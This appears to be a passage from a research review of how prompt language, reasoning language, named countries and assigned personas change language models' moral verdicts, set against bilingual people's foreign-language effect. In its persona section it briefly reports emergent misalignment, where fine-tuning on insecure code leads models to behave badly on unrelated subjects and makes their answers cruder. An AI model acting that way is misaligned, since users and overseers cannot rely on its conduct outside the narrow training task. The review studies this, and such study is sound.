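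Li and colleagues conclude that the models in general keep their priorities when the language changes but vary in how harshly they judge. They ranked the weights by size and compared the rankings. The mean rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order, and no model fell below 0.82.

A rank correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only seven weights to rank. If a model swapped its first concern with its second, its third with its fourth and its fifth with its sixth, the correlation would still be 0.89. The ranking can also stay the same when the size of a weight changes a lot. Grok 4's weight for purity, for example, went from −0.07 in English/English to −0.32 in Chinese/Chinese, almost five times as large. Care has a far larger weight than purity or family authority in every model, so its rank was unlikely to change.

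The weights suggest that the effect depends on which language changes. Changing the reasoning language on the Reddit stories mostly changed the model's severity. The intercept moved by 0.36 on average, the weight for care by 0.12 and every other weight by less than 0.09. When the input language changed, the intercept moved by 0.18, the weights for purity and equality by 0.12 each, and those for loyalty and institutional authority by about 0.10. A story can score up to 2 on a concern, so a change of 0.12 in that concern's weight can matter as much as the change in the intercept. The input language therefore seems to have altered priorities as well as severity, though only modestly.

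Purity stands out because its weight became more negative between English/English and Chinese/Chinese in all nine models, meaning that all of them were more forgiving in Chinese of people guided by purity. Such a consistent change is unlikely to be due to chance, although the nine results are not fully independent because they share the same stories and scores. Some of the apparent change could also come from the scoring, since the five annotating models agreed less about purity than about anything else and scored the English and Chinese versions of each story separately.

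Of the 2,518 flips in the matched pairs, 808 went from lenient to harsh. A model that only became more lenient would produce no flips in that direction. A few of the 808 may come from models that grew more severe, as GLM-4.6 did. The rest need another explanation, such as close cases or changes in how much weight the model gives to different considerations. If that other cause produces equal numbers of flips in both directions, it accounts for 1,616 flips and leaves 902, a little over a third of the total, for the change in severity.

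Li and colleagues do not keep to the severity account when they discuss individual stories. They write that the reasoning language activates different moral frameworks on identical facts, which they call a systematic reweighting. In one story, a woman learns through her husband's background check that her brother has a daughter outside his marriage, and she tells their parents. The English/English verdict was that she had violated her brother's privacy, while the Chinese/Chinese verdict was that she had acted out of concern for the truth and her responsibility to the family. In another, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every thread about a controversial public figure. This was condemned as censorship in English/English and excused as keeping order in Chinese/Chinese.

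These two claims are compatible if the weights are stable on average but shift in particular cases. However, the researchers picked these stories because the verdict flipped and the moral emphasis changed a lot, so the examples can't show that such shifts are systematic. The examples also compare English/English with Chinese/Chinese. Both languages change in that comparison, so it can't show that the reasoning language was responsible.

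Some of the explanations suggest that the model inferred where the events happened from the language. The explanation that excuses the administrator mentions how social media is managed in China. In a third story, a couple ask relatives staying with them not to shower together, and the Chinese explanation appeals to Chinese family culture, although the story came from Reddit. In a regression on moral concerns, a different assumed setting could easily look like a change in weights or severity.

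*One Model, Many Morals* relates models' permissibility verdicts to the moral vocabulary in translated dilemmas. It finds that the weights on all five moral foundations have the same sign in English and Chinese, which is consistent with Li and colleagues. But the pattern is different in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. Care predicts the verdict in four of six languages on the translated dilemmas, but in none on dilemmas collected in each language. Stable priorities may therefore be specific to English and Chinese rather than a general feature of language models.

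### What else changed along with the language

The main problem with the evidence for an effect of reasoning language is that the instruction about language also assigned the model a native speaker's identity. A model playing a Chinese person might judge differently whatever language it reasons in. Li and colleagues reply that changing only the input language, while keeping the identity the same, still flips verdicts. This is true, but it supports only the effect of input language, because the reasoning language never changed without the identity changing too.

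When the researchers gave Ernie the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese and told it that it was a native English speaker, it never followed the instruction to reason in English. It presumably reasoned in Chinese under both the English-speaker and the Chinese-speaker instructions, yet its listed shares of harsh verdicts were 43.6% and 31.5% respectively. If those figures are right, the instruction alone made a difference of 12 points, which is most of what the method would count as Ernie's reasoning effect on these dilemmas.

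The researchers also ran a small experiment on this, with 30 stories and three models. One prompt dropped the native-speaker identity and told the model to answer in Chinese while applying the same ethical principles as in English. Relative to its verdicts under an ordinary English prompt, Ernie flipped 36.7% instead of 50.0%, Qwen3 25.0% instead of 28.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 7.7% instead of 11.5%. Li and colleagues classify Qwen3's flips as a genuine effect of language and Claude's as mixed. But with so few stories, the percentages imply a difference of only four verdicts for Ernie and one for each of the others. The new prompt also both removed the identity and asked for constancy. A cleaner design would cross the two factors and include a prompt that gives the model a native Chinese speaker's identity but asks it to reason in English.

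Another possible confound is that the models deliberated less in Chinese, which may have made them more lenient. Their Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations. But Chinese needs far fewer characters to express the same content, which could account for much of the gap in length. Counting reasoning steps would be a better comparison than counting characters.

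*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gives indirect evidence about the effect of reasoning length. It compares five newer models with extended reasoning on and off, using 100 moral scenarios in five categories. The models named the ethical framework behind their answers, and each framework's share changed by 5 points or less, in directions that varied by developer. DeepSeek's model moved towards utilitarianism, while Claude, Gemini and Qwen3.5 stayed about the same. If switching extended reasoning on or off makes so little difference, shortening it may not do much either. But these labels describe a model's stated priorities, and a model could become more lenient without changing them.

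How much a model's reasoning differed between the languages also did not predict its flips very well. Li and colleagues measured how similar the English and Chinese reasoning was in each matched pair. In the most similar quarter, 14.5% of verdicts still flipped, against 19.3% overall. When the explanations given with the verdicts were also among the most similar, the rate dropped to 2.9%. That drop is not surprising, because the answer format put the verdict before the explanation, and two explanations of the same verdict will tend to be similar.

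Finally, the experiment ran each prompt only once, at temperature 0. The confidence intervals that Li and colleagues report for their flip rates account for the choice of stories but not for the wording of the prompt. The experiment also tested only English and Chinese, so it cannot show whether Chinese in particular makes models lenient or whether any language other than English would. Psychologists studying bilingual people had the same problem and found a way around it.

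### The foreign-language effect in people

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked whether people judge a moral dilemma differently in a foreign language. (This is Albert Costa, not the Costa of the persona study.) They used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a train from killing five people is to push a heavy man in front of it. In their first experiment, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel read the dilemma in either their native language or a foreign one, assigned at random. Of those who read it in a foreign language, 33% would push the man, compared with 20% of those who read it in their native language.

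This effect could have come from the particular languages, since someone who reads the dilemma in Spanish may be influenced by norms they associate with Spanish-speaking societies. The second experiment therefore tested 397 native speakers of Spanish who had learned English and 328 native speakers of English who had learned Spanish. Among the English speakers, 18% would push the man when reading in English and 40% when reading in Spanish. Among the Spanish speakers, 19% would push him when reading in Spanish and 47% when reading in English. Overall, 18% would push him in their native language and 44% in their foreign language. People were more willing to push in their foreign language, whichever language it was, so the culture associated with the language can't be the explanation.

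Participants also judged the switch dilemma, where pulling a lever diverts the train towards one man. About 80% would pull it in either language. This counts against the idea that people answer at random in a language they find difficult, which would have moved the figure towards 50%. Albert Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to pushing someone, leaving more room for weighing costs and benefits. The effect was 20 percentage points among people who rated themselves as more proficient and 32 among the less proficient.

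Later work still finds the effect, but it is smaller and harder to explain. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, again found it in the footbridge dilemma but not in the lever version. Emotions were weaker in the foreign language in both dilemmas, but this did not account for the change in judgment. Geipel and colleagues propose that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, gave 16 dilemmas, half in Catalan and half in Spanish, to 52 students who had been highly proficient in both since early in life. The language made no difference to their answers.

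*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that found the foreign-language effect only in dilemmas with direct physical contact, such as the footbridge. Even there, it fell below the usual threshold for a small effect. The review suggests that the effect may be small and unreliable, or that a foreign language may act through several distinct factors at once. The second possibility resembles the problem of telling severity from priorities in models. Someone who would push the man may care more about the five lives, feel less bound by the rule against killing, or be less reluctant to act, and a single yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish these.

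The comparison with models is somewhat closer than it seems from the footbridge dilemma alone. According to *Thinking in a Non-native Language*, an article on foreign languages and decision-making, the effect extends to how people judge other people's transgressions, which is roughly what models do with the Reddit stories.

But the human effect depends on a language being foreign, and it isn't clear which language is foreign to a model that learned English and Chinese in the same training run. If the developer's language counted as native, models from Chinese and American companies should shift in opposite directions, but Ernie, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer harsh verdicts in Chinese/Chinese than in English/English on both sets of dilemmas, and so did OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The two proposed causes of the human effect don't carry over easily either. People may attach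 less emotion or fewer norms to a second language because of how they acquire it, but nothing in Li and colleagues' results indicates that Chinese text has a weaker link to emotion or norms in these models.

The experiments also measured different things. Albert Costa and colleagues asked each person in only one language, because someone who has just answered in English will remember the answer when asked again in Spanish. Their 26-point difference is therefore a net shift between groups, and the share of people who would answer differently in the other language is unknown. Li and colleagues could count individual flips because a model that starts each conversation afresh can judge the same story in every condition. They note that they had no measure of how often people change their own verdicts on stories like these, so it is unclear whether 18% is a high flip rate by human standards.

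## Do the differences follow the moral views of the language's speakers?

Some of the variation between languages could be good. Hindi speakers presumably wrote most of the Hindi text that a model learns from, so the model may have picked up their moral views. If a question in Hindi brings out those views, a verdict that differs from the English one may reflect what Hindi speakers think. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) call this the intuitive hypothesis in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*.

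The hypothesis predicts more than a difference between languages. Let $A(p,s)$ be how well a model's answers to prompts in language *p* agree with the judgments of people who speak language *s*. If the model has learned Hindi speakers' views and applies them when it reads Hindi, then

$$A(\text{Hindi},\text{Hindi}) > A(\text{English},\text{Hindi})$$

If the differences follow speakers' moral views, a model's verdicts should agree more with those of Hindi speakers when it is asked in Hindi than when it is asked in English. Most studies instead compare its agreement with Hindi speakers when asked in Hindi, $A(\text{Hindi},\text{Hindi})$, with its agreement with English speakers when asked in English, $A(\text{English},\text{English})$. That comparison can show that a model agrees less with Hindi speakers than with English speakers, but not whether switching to Hindi increased its agreement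 with Hindi speakers.

### How well do verdicts match native judgments?

*One Model, Many Morals* compares models' verdicts with those of native speakers. It tests 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on four collections of moral cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The paper first appeared in September 2025, but its revised version includes the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families from 2026, so it covers newer models than the other cross-language tests of verdicts.

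Two of the collections come with judgments by English speakers and one with judgments by Chinese speakers. The fourth, UniMoral, has 194 dilemmas per language, each with a choice between two actions. The right answer is the action most native annotators chose.

The researchers scored the models with a measure called F1, which combines two proportions. For the verdict "permissible", precision (*P*) is the share of the model's "permissible" verdicts that match the annotators', and recall (*R*) is the share of the annotators' "permissible" verdicts that the model also gives:

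$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the annotators call 60 acts out of 100 permissible, and the model calls 50 permissible, including 45 of those 60. Precision is 0.90, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.82. The same calculation for "not permissible" gives an F1 of 0.78. The paper reports a weighted F1, which averages the two scores, weighting each by the number of acts to which the annotators gave that verdict. In this example it is 0.80.

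A low F1 score means that the model's verdicts often differ from the annotators', but it doesn't measure how often the model's verdicts change between languages. A model could give identical verdicts in English and Hindi and still score lower in Hindi because Hindi speakers judged the cases differently from English speakers. It could also get the same score in both languages while often giving different verdicts, if it gets different cases wrong in each.

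On UniMoral, the average score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they seem, because the Hindi score is suspiciously low. Random answers would score about 0.5, and giving the same answer every time would score 0.33 if the two answers were equally common. Even a model with thoroughly English values should agree with Hindi speakers more often than chance.

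The scores of individual models suggest a technical problem. Gemma 4 26B scored 0.13 on the Hindi dilemmas but 0.93 on simpler Hindi cases about clear wrongdoing, so it evidently understands the language. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model, scored 0.79 on the Hindi dilemmas, slightly above its English score. The Hindi average was also 0.32 on a set of rule-breaking cases that came with English speakers' judgments. If the models had been giving English speakers' answers in Hindi, they would have done well on that set and badly on UniMoral. They did equally badly on both, as they might if they kept choosing the same option or if the software could not read many of their replies. In one example in the paper, the Hindi reply contained no readable verdict.

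The gap between English and the three middle languages is more informative, although it has several possible causes. The paper describes the UniMoral dilemmas as native to each language, so the English ones may be easier. Annotators may also be more divided in some languages, and a majority vote doesn't show how close the vote was. *One Model, Many Morals* summarises work by Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), who found that models match human judgments more often when people largely agree.

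The researchers also report that verdicts on UniMoral differed between English, Spanish and Russian in only 9% to 13% of cases. This comparison makes sense only if the dilemmas correspond across languages. If they do, so few differences could hardly produce the 0.18 gap between the English and Russian scores unless the Russian annotators chose differently from the English ones. The models would then have answered much the same way in both languages even though the speakers' judgments differed.

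The Chinese collection can test the hypothesis because the annotators stay the same and only the language of the prompt changes. Chinese prompts should have come closest to the Chinese annotators, but they did not. The paper reports the highest average for Russian (0.51), followed closely by English, Chinese and Spanish. Averaging its model-by-model scores gives a slightly different order, with English at 0.52, Russian at 0.51 and Chinese at 0.46. The order means little because all of these scores are close to chance, and the models hardly tracked the Chinese annotators in any language.

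To compare reasoning as well as verdicts, the researchers had a second model score Qwen3.5 27B's explanations against ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall welfare, had the largest share in five of the six languages, at 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, had the largest share, at 0.38. The researchers note that this fits earlier research on the importance of duty in South Asian moral norms.

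This is the best sign of cultural knowledge in the study, but the same model scored only 0.34 against the Hindi annotators. Its explanations also tended to be shorter in Hindi, and a short explanation that states a rule without weighing consequences will look deontological. Utilitarianism dominates partly because the prompts for several sets of cases told the model which framework to apply. One Hindi prompt began by telling the model it was an expert in utilitarian ethics.

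### Do answers to survey questions come closer?

Large opinion surveys cover far more people than a set of annotated dilemmas. Vicario and colleagues used 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. In these surveys, people in many countries rate how justifiable acts such as tax evasion, abortion and political violence are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Vicario and colleagues put each question to GPT-4o Mini ten times in the languages of the original questionnaires and compared the average answers with those of each country's population.

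GPT-4o Mini's answers varied with the language, but they matched the population's survey answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and colleagues also measured how far apart each pair of countries was in the surveys and in the model's answers. Countries they class as WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) were closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

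The pattern depended on the topic. The model condemned bribery, fare-dodging and benefit fraud in nearly every language, more harshly than people do. People disagree a great deal about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, but the model's answers on these topics stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries, whatever the language. People in almost every country reject political violence, but the model's answers on it varied more than people's views do, and many moved to the middle of the scale.

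The direction of the shift on those sexual and medical questions is unclear. Vicario and colleagues write that the model was more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries. But people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these acts, so if the model's answers cluster around WEIRD values, we would expect it to be more accepting than people elsewhere.

Part of the compression comes from the method itself, because countries share languages. About 86% of the Kenyan questionnaires were in English, so the model's score for Kenya is mostly its score for English, and will be similar to Britain's regardless of what the model has learned about Kenyans. Egypt, Iraq and Morocco all receive the same Arabic score.

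Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, used the newer version of the moral foundations questionnaire, which has 36 items rated from 1 to 5. Four models answered it 100 times in each of eight languages. For six of the languages, Aksoy compared their answers with those of 100 human respondents. The models' answers were closest to the human ones in English, where the models also differed least from one another. Their answers were further from the human ones in Arabic and Japanese.

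For loyalty and purity, the differences between languages do not seem to match the speakers' values, even in direction. Earlier research cited in *One Model, Many Morals* emphasises the importance of loyalty, authority and purity in several non-Western cultures. Yet all four models gave loyalty and purity higher average scores in the languages that Aksoy groups as Western (English, French, Spanish and Russian) than in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. For loyalty, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.81 in the first group and 3.24 in the second.

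Aksoy also found that GPT-4o Mini's loyalty and authority scores did not differ significantly from human scores. But that comparison pools the languages, so a score that is too high in one can cancel a score that is too low in another. English is also not always the best match. In MultiTP, Llama 3.1 70B's trolley choices were closer to human choices in Chinese than in English. Both questionnaire studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

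### Do models pick up experience of corruption?

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, starts from a particular reason why speakers of two languages would disagree, whereas neither questionnaire study tests one. People who live with corrupt officials may come to see bribery as a sensible way around a broken system, and may write about it that way. A model that learns from their text might then be more tolerant of bribery in their language.

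Powdthavee tested this in nine languages, chosen to range from Danish, spoken in a country with very little corruption, to Bengali. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how acceptable various acts were on a scale from 1 to 5. Powdthavee ran two studies and registered the hypotheses for both before collecting data.

The first study stated the institutional setting explicitly, for instance by asking about an informal payment to an official in return for a permit. Its 48,128 ratings did not support the hypothesis. Ratings differed across languages no more on these cases than on private matters such as deceiving a friend. Overall, language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in the ratings.

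Powdthavee suspected that explicit mentions of corruption trigger a standard response, learned in post-training, that is the same in every language and hides any differences. The second study therefore added ambiguous versions of the cases, without the explicit cues. The spread between languages was significantly larger on the ambiguous cases than on the private ones (*p* = .007), but the spread on the explicit cases was not (*p* = .142). The planned test of whether ambiguity made the difference compared ambiguous cases directly with explicit ones, and it did not reach significance (*p* = .086).

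Powdthavee also checked whether languages from countries with very different institutions gave more different ratings. For the ambiguous cases, the correlation across the 36 pairs of languages was 0.16, which could easily be chance. For the explicit cases it was −0.28, and the difference between the two correlations was significant (*p* = .036). This p-value is probably too low, because the calculation treats the 36 pairs as independent although each language appears in eight of them, and Powdthavee did not apply the planned correction for testing several hypotheses. Leaving out Chinese raises the correlation for the ambiguous cases to 0.52, but Powdthavee decided to do this after the results were in and presents it as something for a new study to confirm.

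Some results fit the hypothesis. On ambiguous cases about extortion by the state and betrayal within organisations, the models were stricter in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali. Other results do not fit it, since the models were most permissive in Hindi, although Bengali comes from the more corrupt setting by the index used, and their ratings in Danish and Chinese were almost the same. The differences were also small. On the ambiguous case where the languages varied most, the standard deviation between them was about a third of a point. Even a clear result would not show that the models share the speakers' views, because the study compares ratings with measures of corruption, the rule of law and press freedom, rather than with people's own judgments of the cases.

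In Chinese, DeepSeek V3 judged cases involving institutions more strictly than the four Western models in the comparison did. In the second study, it did not clearly differ from them on private matters in Chinese. Powdthavee attributes this pattern to political content moderation. If that is right, a developer's restrictions can make a model's verdicts differ in one language for reasons unrelated to the moral views of the people who speak it.

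### What happens when the prompt names a country?

Language is an indirect clue to culture, since someone writing in Spanish may live in Madrid or Lima. Researchers can instead keep the language fixed and name a country or culture in the prompt, a method known as cultural framing or cultural prompting. Powdthavee cites an important early study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), for the finding that models express values like those of English-speaking and Protestant European societies. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on models with a similar Western bias, which found that naming a culture could move a model's answers towards those of people from that culture.

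Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested several ways of indicating the country in a prompt. They put 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B, for 13 pairings of a language with a country. One version of the prompt relied on the language alone. The others told the model where the user came from, asked it to speak as someone from that country, or asked it to predict how people there would answer.

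Naming the country often changed the answers substantially, but not always towards those of its people. In three of the four models, asking the model to predict people's answers was the most reliable way to move its answers closer to theirs. Asking it to adapt to the user or play a role worked less well or less consistently. The answers improved mainly on religion, gender roles, and attitudes to work and material values, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

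To compare the effect of a country's name with that of a language, a study has to vary both. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) combines English and Chinese prompts with American and Chinese cultural instructions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses a similar design with more countries. It measures how far three models' answers lean towards individualism, which stresses personal autonomy, or collectivism, which stresses the family or group.

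Naming the country had a large effect in all three models (0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations), and the paper calls it the dominant signal. With the country already named, switching from English to the local language made Claude significantly more collectivist and Gemini significantly less so. The third model followed the named country whatever the language. If a language reliably brought out its speakers' values, it should shift both Claude and Gemini in the same direction. However, the study measures general values rather than verdicts on cases, so the country's name may not outweigh the language to the same degree in a moral dilemma.

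*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that evaluations of cultural alignment like these are unreliable. This worry is serious because relabeling the options changes many trolley verdicts. A model whose answers depend on a questionnaire's layout may appear to share Indian values under one layout and Swedish values under another.

Wedgwood and colleagues' study is open to this objection. Its 21,008 answers work out at exactly one for each combination of model, prompt, question and country, so there are no repeats to show how much the answers vary by chance. Still, chance alone would be unlikely to favour the same type of prompt in three of the four models. The large effects of naming a country in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* are also hard to dismiss as noise, because they appear in every model. The objection is stronger against findings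 about language, where the effects tend to be smaller and change direction from model to model.

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) point out that survey questions often draw a neutral reply or one shaped by safety training, which may hide what the model would otherwise favour. They therefore turn the questions into practical dilemmas and measure the probability of each answer. If a model gives a neutral reply about abortion in every language, that may reflect its post-training more than what it learned from each language's text.

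### Knowledge, competence or stereotype?

Models seem to have some cultural knowledge. If GPT-5.4 or Claude can predict how people in a country would answer, it has learned something about them. But a model that can predict what Indians tend to think won't necessarily answer that way when the question is in Hindi, and the evidence that language alone has this effect is weak. *One Model, Many Morals* reports that a 2025 study of 75 countries by Ramezani and Xu found a similar mismatch between the ethics models express and the cultural norms they infer.

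A lack of local text does not fully explain the mismatch. *One Model, Many Morals* searched the training data of one model, OLMo 2 32B, for passages that matched its replies. For Hindi replies, most of the matching web pages with a known address were in Hindi and came from South Asia, although the pages that matched most often were mainly in English. Only about 3% of the words in the model's English replies were copied directly, and the share was similarly low in other languages. Although a match does not prove that a page influenced a verdict, the matches suggest that a model can draw on local text without reaching verdicts that match local moral views.

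If the differences instead came from weaker competence in some languages, the model would misread dilemmas or lose track of its instructions in those languages, and its verdicts should agree less with everyone's judgments, including those of English speakers. This happened on the Hindi rule-breaking cases, and GPT-4's difficulty in applying an explicit moral policy in Hindi also suggests weaker competence. Larger models should also do better. They did in the Qwen3.5 family, with especially large gains in Arabic and Hindi, but in the Gemma 4 family the largest model did worse in both languages than some of the smaller ones.

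Stereotypes are harder to distinguish from knowledge, because many contain some truth. A model that relies on them should do well on famous differences between countries and badly on less familiar ones. Wedgwood and colleagues found that naming the country helped with religion and gender roles but much less with trust in institutions, which fits this pattern. Their results would also fit if the model had simply learned more about religion and gender roles because people write more about them. Powdthavee cites work, including *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in which models overestimated the moral concern of Western populations and underestimated that of others. More text about a country might not correct such an error if the text repeats the stereotype.

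The range of a model's answers could help distinguish knowledge of a culture from a stereotype. If Indians are divided on divorce, a model with good knowledge of India should predict the division, whereas a stereotype would give nearly every Indian the same view. Averages and majority votes can't reveal this. More encouragingly, when Dang and colleagues pushed a model's answers along one dimension of cultural values, the answers also shifted along another, much as the two dimensions go together in human surveys. A crude stereotype could reproduce some of that pattern, but the model has at least learned that certain values tend to occur together.

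A better experiment would ask Hindi and English speakers to judge the same dilemmas, then put those dilemmas to a model in both languages, with and without naming a country. If Hindi prompts bring out the model's cultural knowledge, they should move its verdicts towards the Hindi speakers' specifically where the two groups disagree. If the model is less competent in Hindi, its Hindi verdicts should also match the speakers' less often where the two groups agree.

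## How far does an assigned persona move a model's moral answers?

Giving a model a one-sentence persona usually changes its moral answers. Costa and colleagues measured this effect in the most detail. They took 100 short character descriptions from a public collection and had 15 models from six developers answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), which reused these characters, quotes one of them as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". In that role, a model rated, for example, how far it agreed that all children need to learn respect for authority. Each model answered each of the 30 items ten times in each role, at a temperature of 0.1, for a total of 30,000 answers per model.

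### Spread within a persona and between personas

A model's ten answers to one question in one role may differ from each other, and its average answer may also differ from role to role. Costa and colleagues measure the two separately. Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average of the ten ratings for persona *p* on question *q*, and $\sigma_{pq}$ their standard deviation. Moral robustness is one divided by the average of these standard deviations:

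$$R=\frac{1}{\bar\sigma},\qquad \bar\sigma=\frac{1}{100\times 30}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}$$

Moral susceptibility is the standard deviation of the 100 persona averages on a question, averaged over the 30 questions:

$$S=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{q}\tau_q,\qquad \tau_q=\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2}$$

Robustness has no natural unit, so it is easier to turn it back into points on the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 5:

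| Model | Robustness | Spread within a persona (points) | Spread between personas (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

If nine of ten answers are identical and the tenth differs by one point, the standard deviation of the ten is 0.32. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 0.009 would result if about 90 of the 3,000 combinations of persona and question contained one such differing answer and the rest had ten identical answers. DeepSeek V3's average would result if nearly every combination contained one.

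Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered almost identically each time it played a given persona, but its answers differed between personas about as much as Grok 4's did. The spread of its answers between personas was about 80 times the spread within them. Even for DeepSeek V3, the spread between personas was more than twice the spread within them. Across the 15 models, how steadily a model answered within a persona (robustness) was unrelated to how much its answers changed between personas (susceptibility), with a correlation of −0.03.

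The low temperature exaggerates the differences in robustness. For example, two models might both choose between ratings of 3 and 4, with the first scoring 4 above 3 by 0.2 and the second by 0.9. At a temperature of 0.1, the first would answer 3 about 12% of the time and have a robustness of about 3, while the second would answer 3 about once in 8,000 times and have a robustness of about 90. At a temperature of 1, their robustness would be 2.0 and 2.2. Costa and colleagues found that the robustness scores of five OpenAI models also moved further apart as the temperature fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5's robustness is 33 times DeepSeek V3's, but the gap may be much smaller at the settings people normally use.

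Susceptibility depends more on the choice of characters than on temperature. A hundred tour guides would presumably produce a smaller spread than a hundred political activists. Some characters in this set had large effects. Without a persona, the models averaged 2.55 on authority and 1.95 on purity. One character raised these averages to 4.58 and 4.40, and another lowered them to 1.64 and 1.02. Costa and colleagues repeated their prompts without rewording them, so it is unclear how much of the spread would appear if only the wording of a single character's description changed.

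### Does training explain the difference?

Costa and colleagues infer from differences between model families that post-training mainly determines robustness, while pretraining mainly determines susceptibility. A model's family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). Claude models were by far the most robust, Gemini and GPT were in the middle, and Llama, DeepSeek and Grok were the least robust. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. Susceptibility varied much less, and its differences between families were not statistically significant. These results roughly fit the inference, since developers pretrain on similar text but do post-training in their own ways.

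But models from one family usually share much of their pretraining as well, so a family resemblance can't show which training stage caused it. The software a company uses to serve its models could also contribute, if it applies the temperature setting differently from other companies' software. Costa and colleagues also didn't rule out an effect of family on susceptibility. Family accounted for 54% of the variation, compared with about 36% on average if the 15 models were divided at random into six groups. With so few models, a moderate family effect could easily miss statistical significance.

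A better test would further train copies of one model in different ways. Costa and Vicente did this with four models to study emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies answer the questionnaire in the same 100 roles.

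Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average and cut robustness by 75%, so pretraining does not permanently set a model's susceptibility. Training on harmless, secure code also cut robustness, by 60% on average. When Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a personality questionnaire, training on secure code changed susceptibility by only 1%. In two Qwen models, training on harmless medical examples lowered robustness by 26% and susceptibility by 2% and 13%. The original inference may therefore be roughly right about ordinary post-training, which seems to affect robustness more, but it doesn't hold for all post-training.

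These results also show that a model can be highly susceptible without portraying its characters well. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating in 19% of its answers before it was trained on insecure code and in 73% afterward. If a model that used to answer 2 as one character and 4 as another now answers 0 and 5, its susceptibility rises even though its portrayals have become cruder.

### Do personas change verdicts on cases?

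Experiments that test personas on moral cases go back at least to *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which took 62 moral dilemmas from psychology papers and asked 25 people about each. A version of GPT-3.5 matched the human answer (yes, no or ambiguous) on 32% of the dilemmas without a persona. With personas, its agreement ranged from 18.5% to 37.1% and averaged 28.9%. Random guessing among the three answers would match about a third of the time, so the model did badly with or without a persona, and the best of many personas would look good partly by luck.

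In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 self-driving car scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. The models answered as 14 personas in seven contrasting pairs, such as a man and a woman or a conservative and a progressive. From each persona's choices, the researchers estimated nine preferences on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. They then calculated the straight-line distance between the preferences of the two personas in each pair.

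GPT-4o's choices changed modestly between most pairs of personas, but its conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. Much of that gap came from social status, because the conservative persona favoured people of higher status while the progressive persona favoured people of lower status, reversing the preference GPT-4o showed without a persona. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reversed their preferences more often. Among human participants, no group reversed any of the nine preferences, whether grouped by age, politics or any of the other categories.

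Kim and colleagues did not test how much the models' answers change when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. This matters most for Llama 2 7B, whose choices are very sensitive to labels. For GPT-4o, the other six persona pairs are a rough substitute for that test. Swapping "conservative" for "progressive" alters the prompt no more than swapping "a man" for "a woman" does, but it had a much larger effect, so the political content probably caused the difference.

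However, the political personas did not closely match the people they were meant to represent. Real conservatives and progressives made similar choices in the Moral Machine. Without a persona, GPT-4o was 0.85 away from human participants as a whole. As a progressive, it was 1.16 away from progressive participants, and as a conservative it was 0.90 away from conservative ones. GPT-4o's answers as a progressive seem to reflect a stereotype of whom progressives think a car should spare more than the group's real views.

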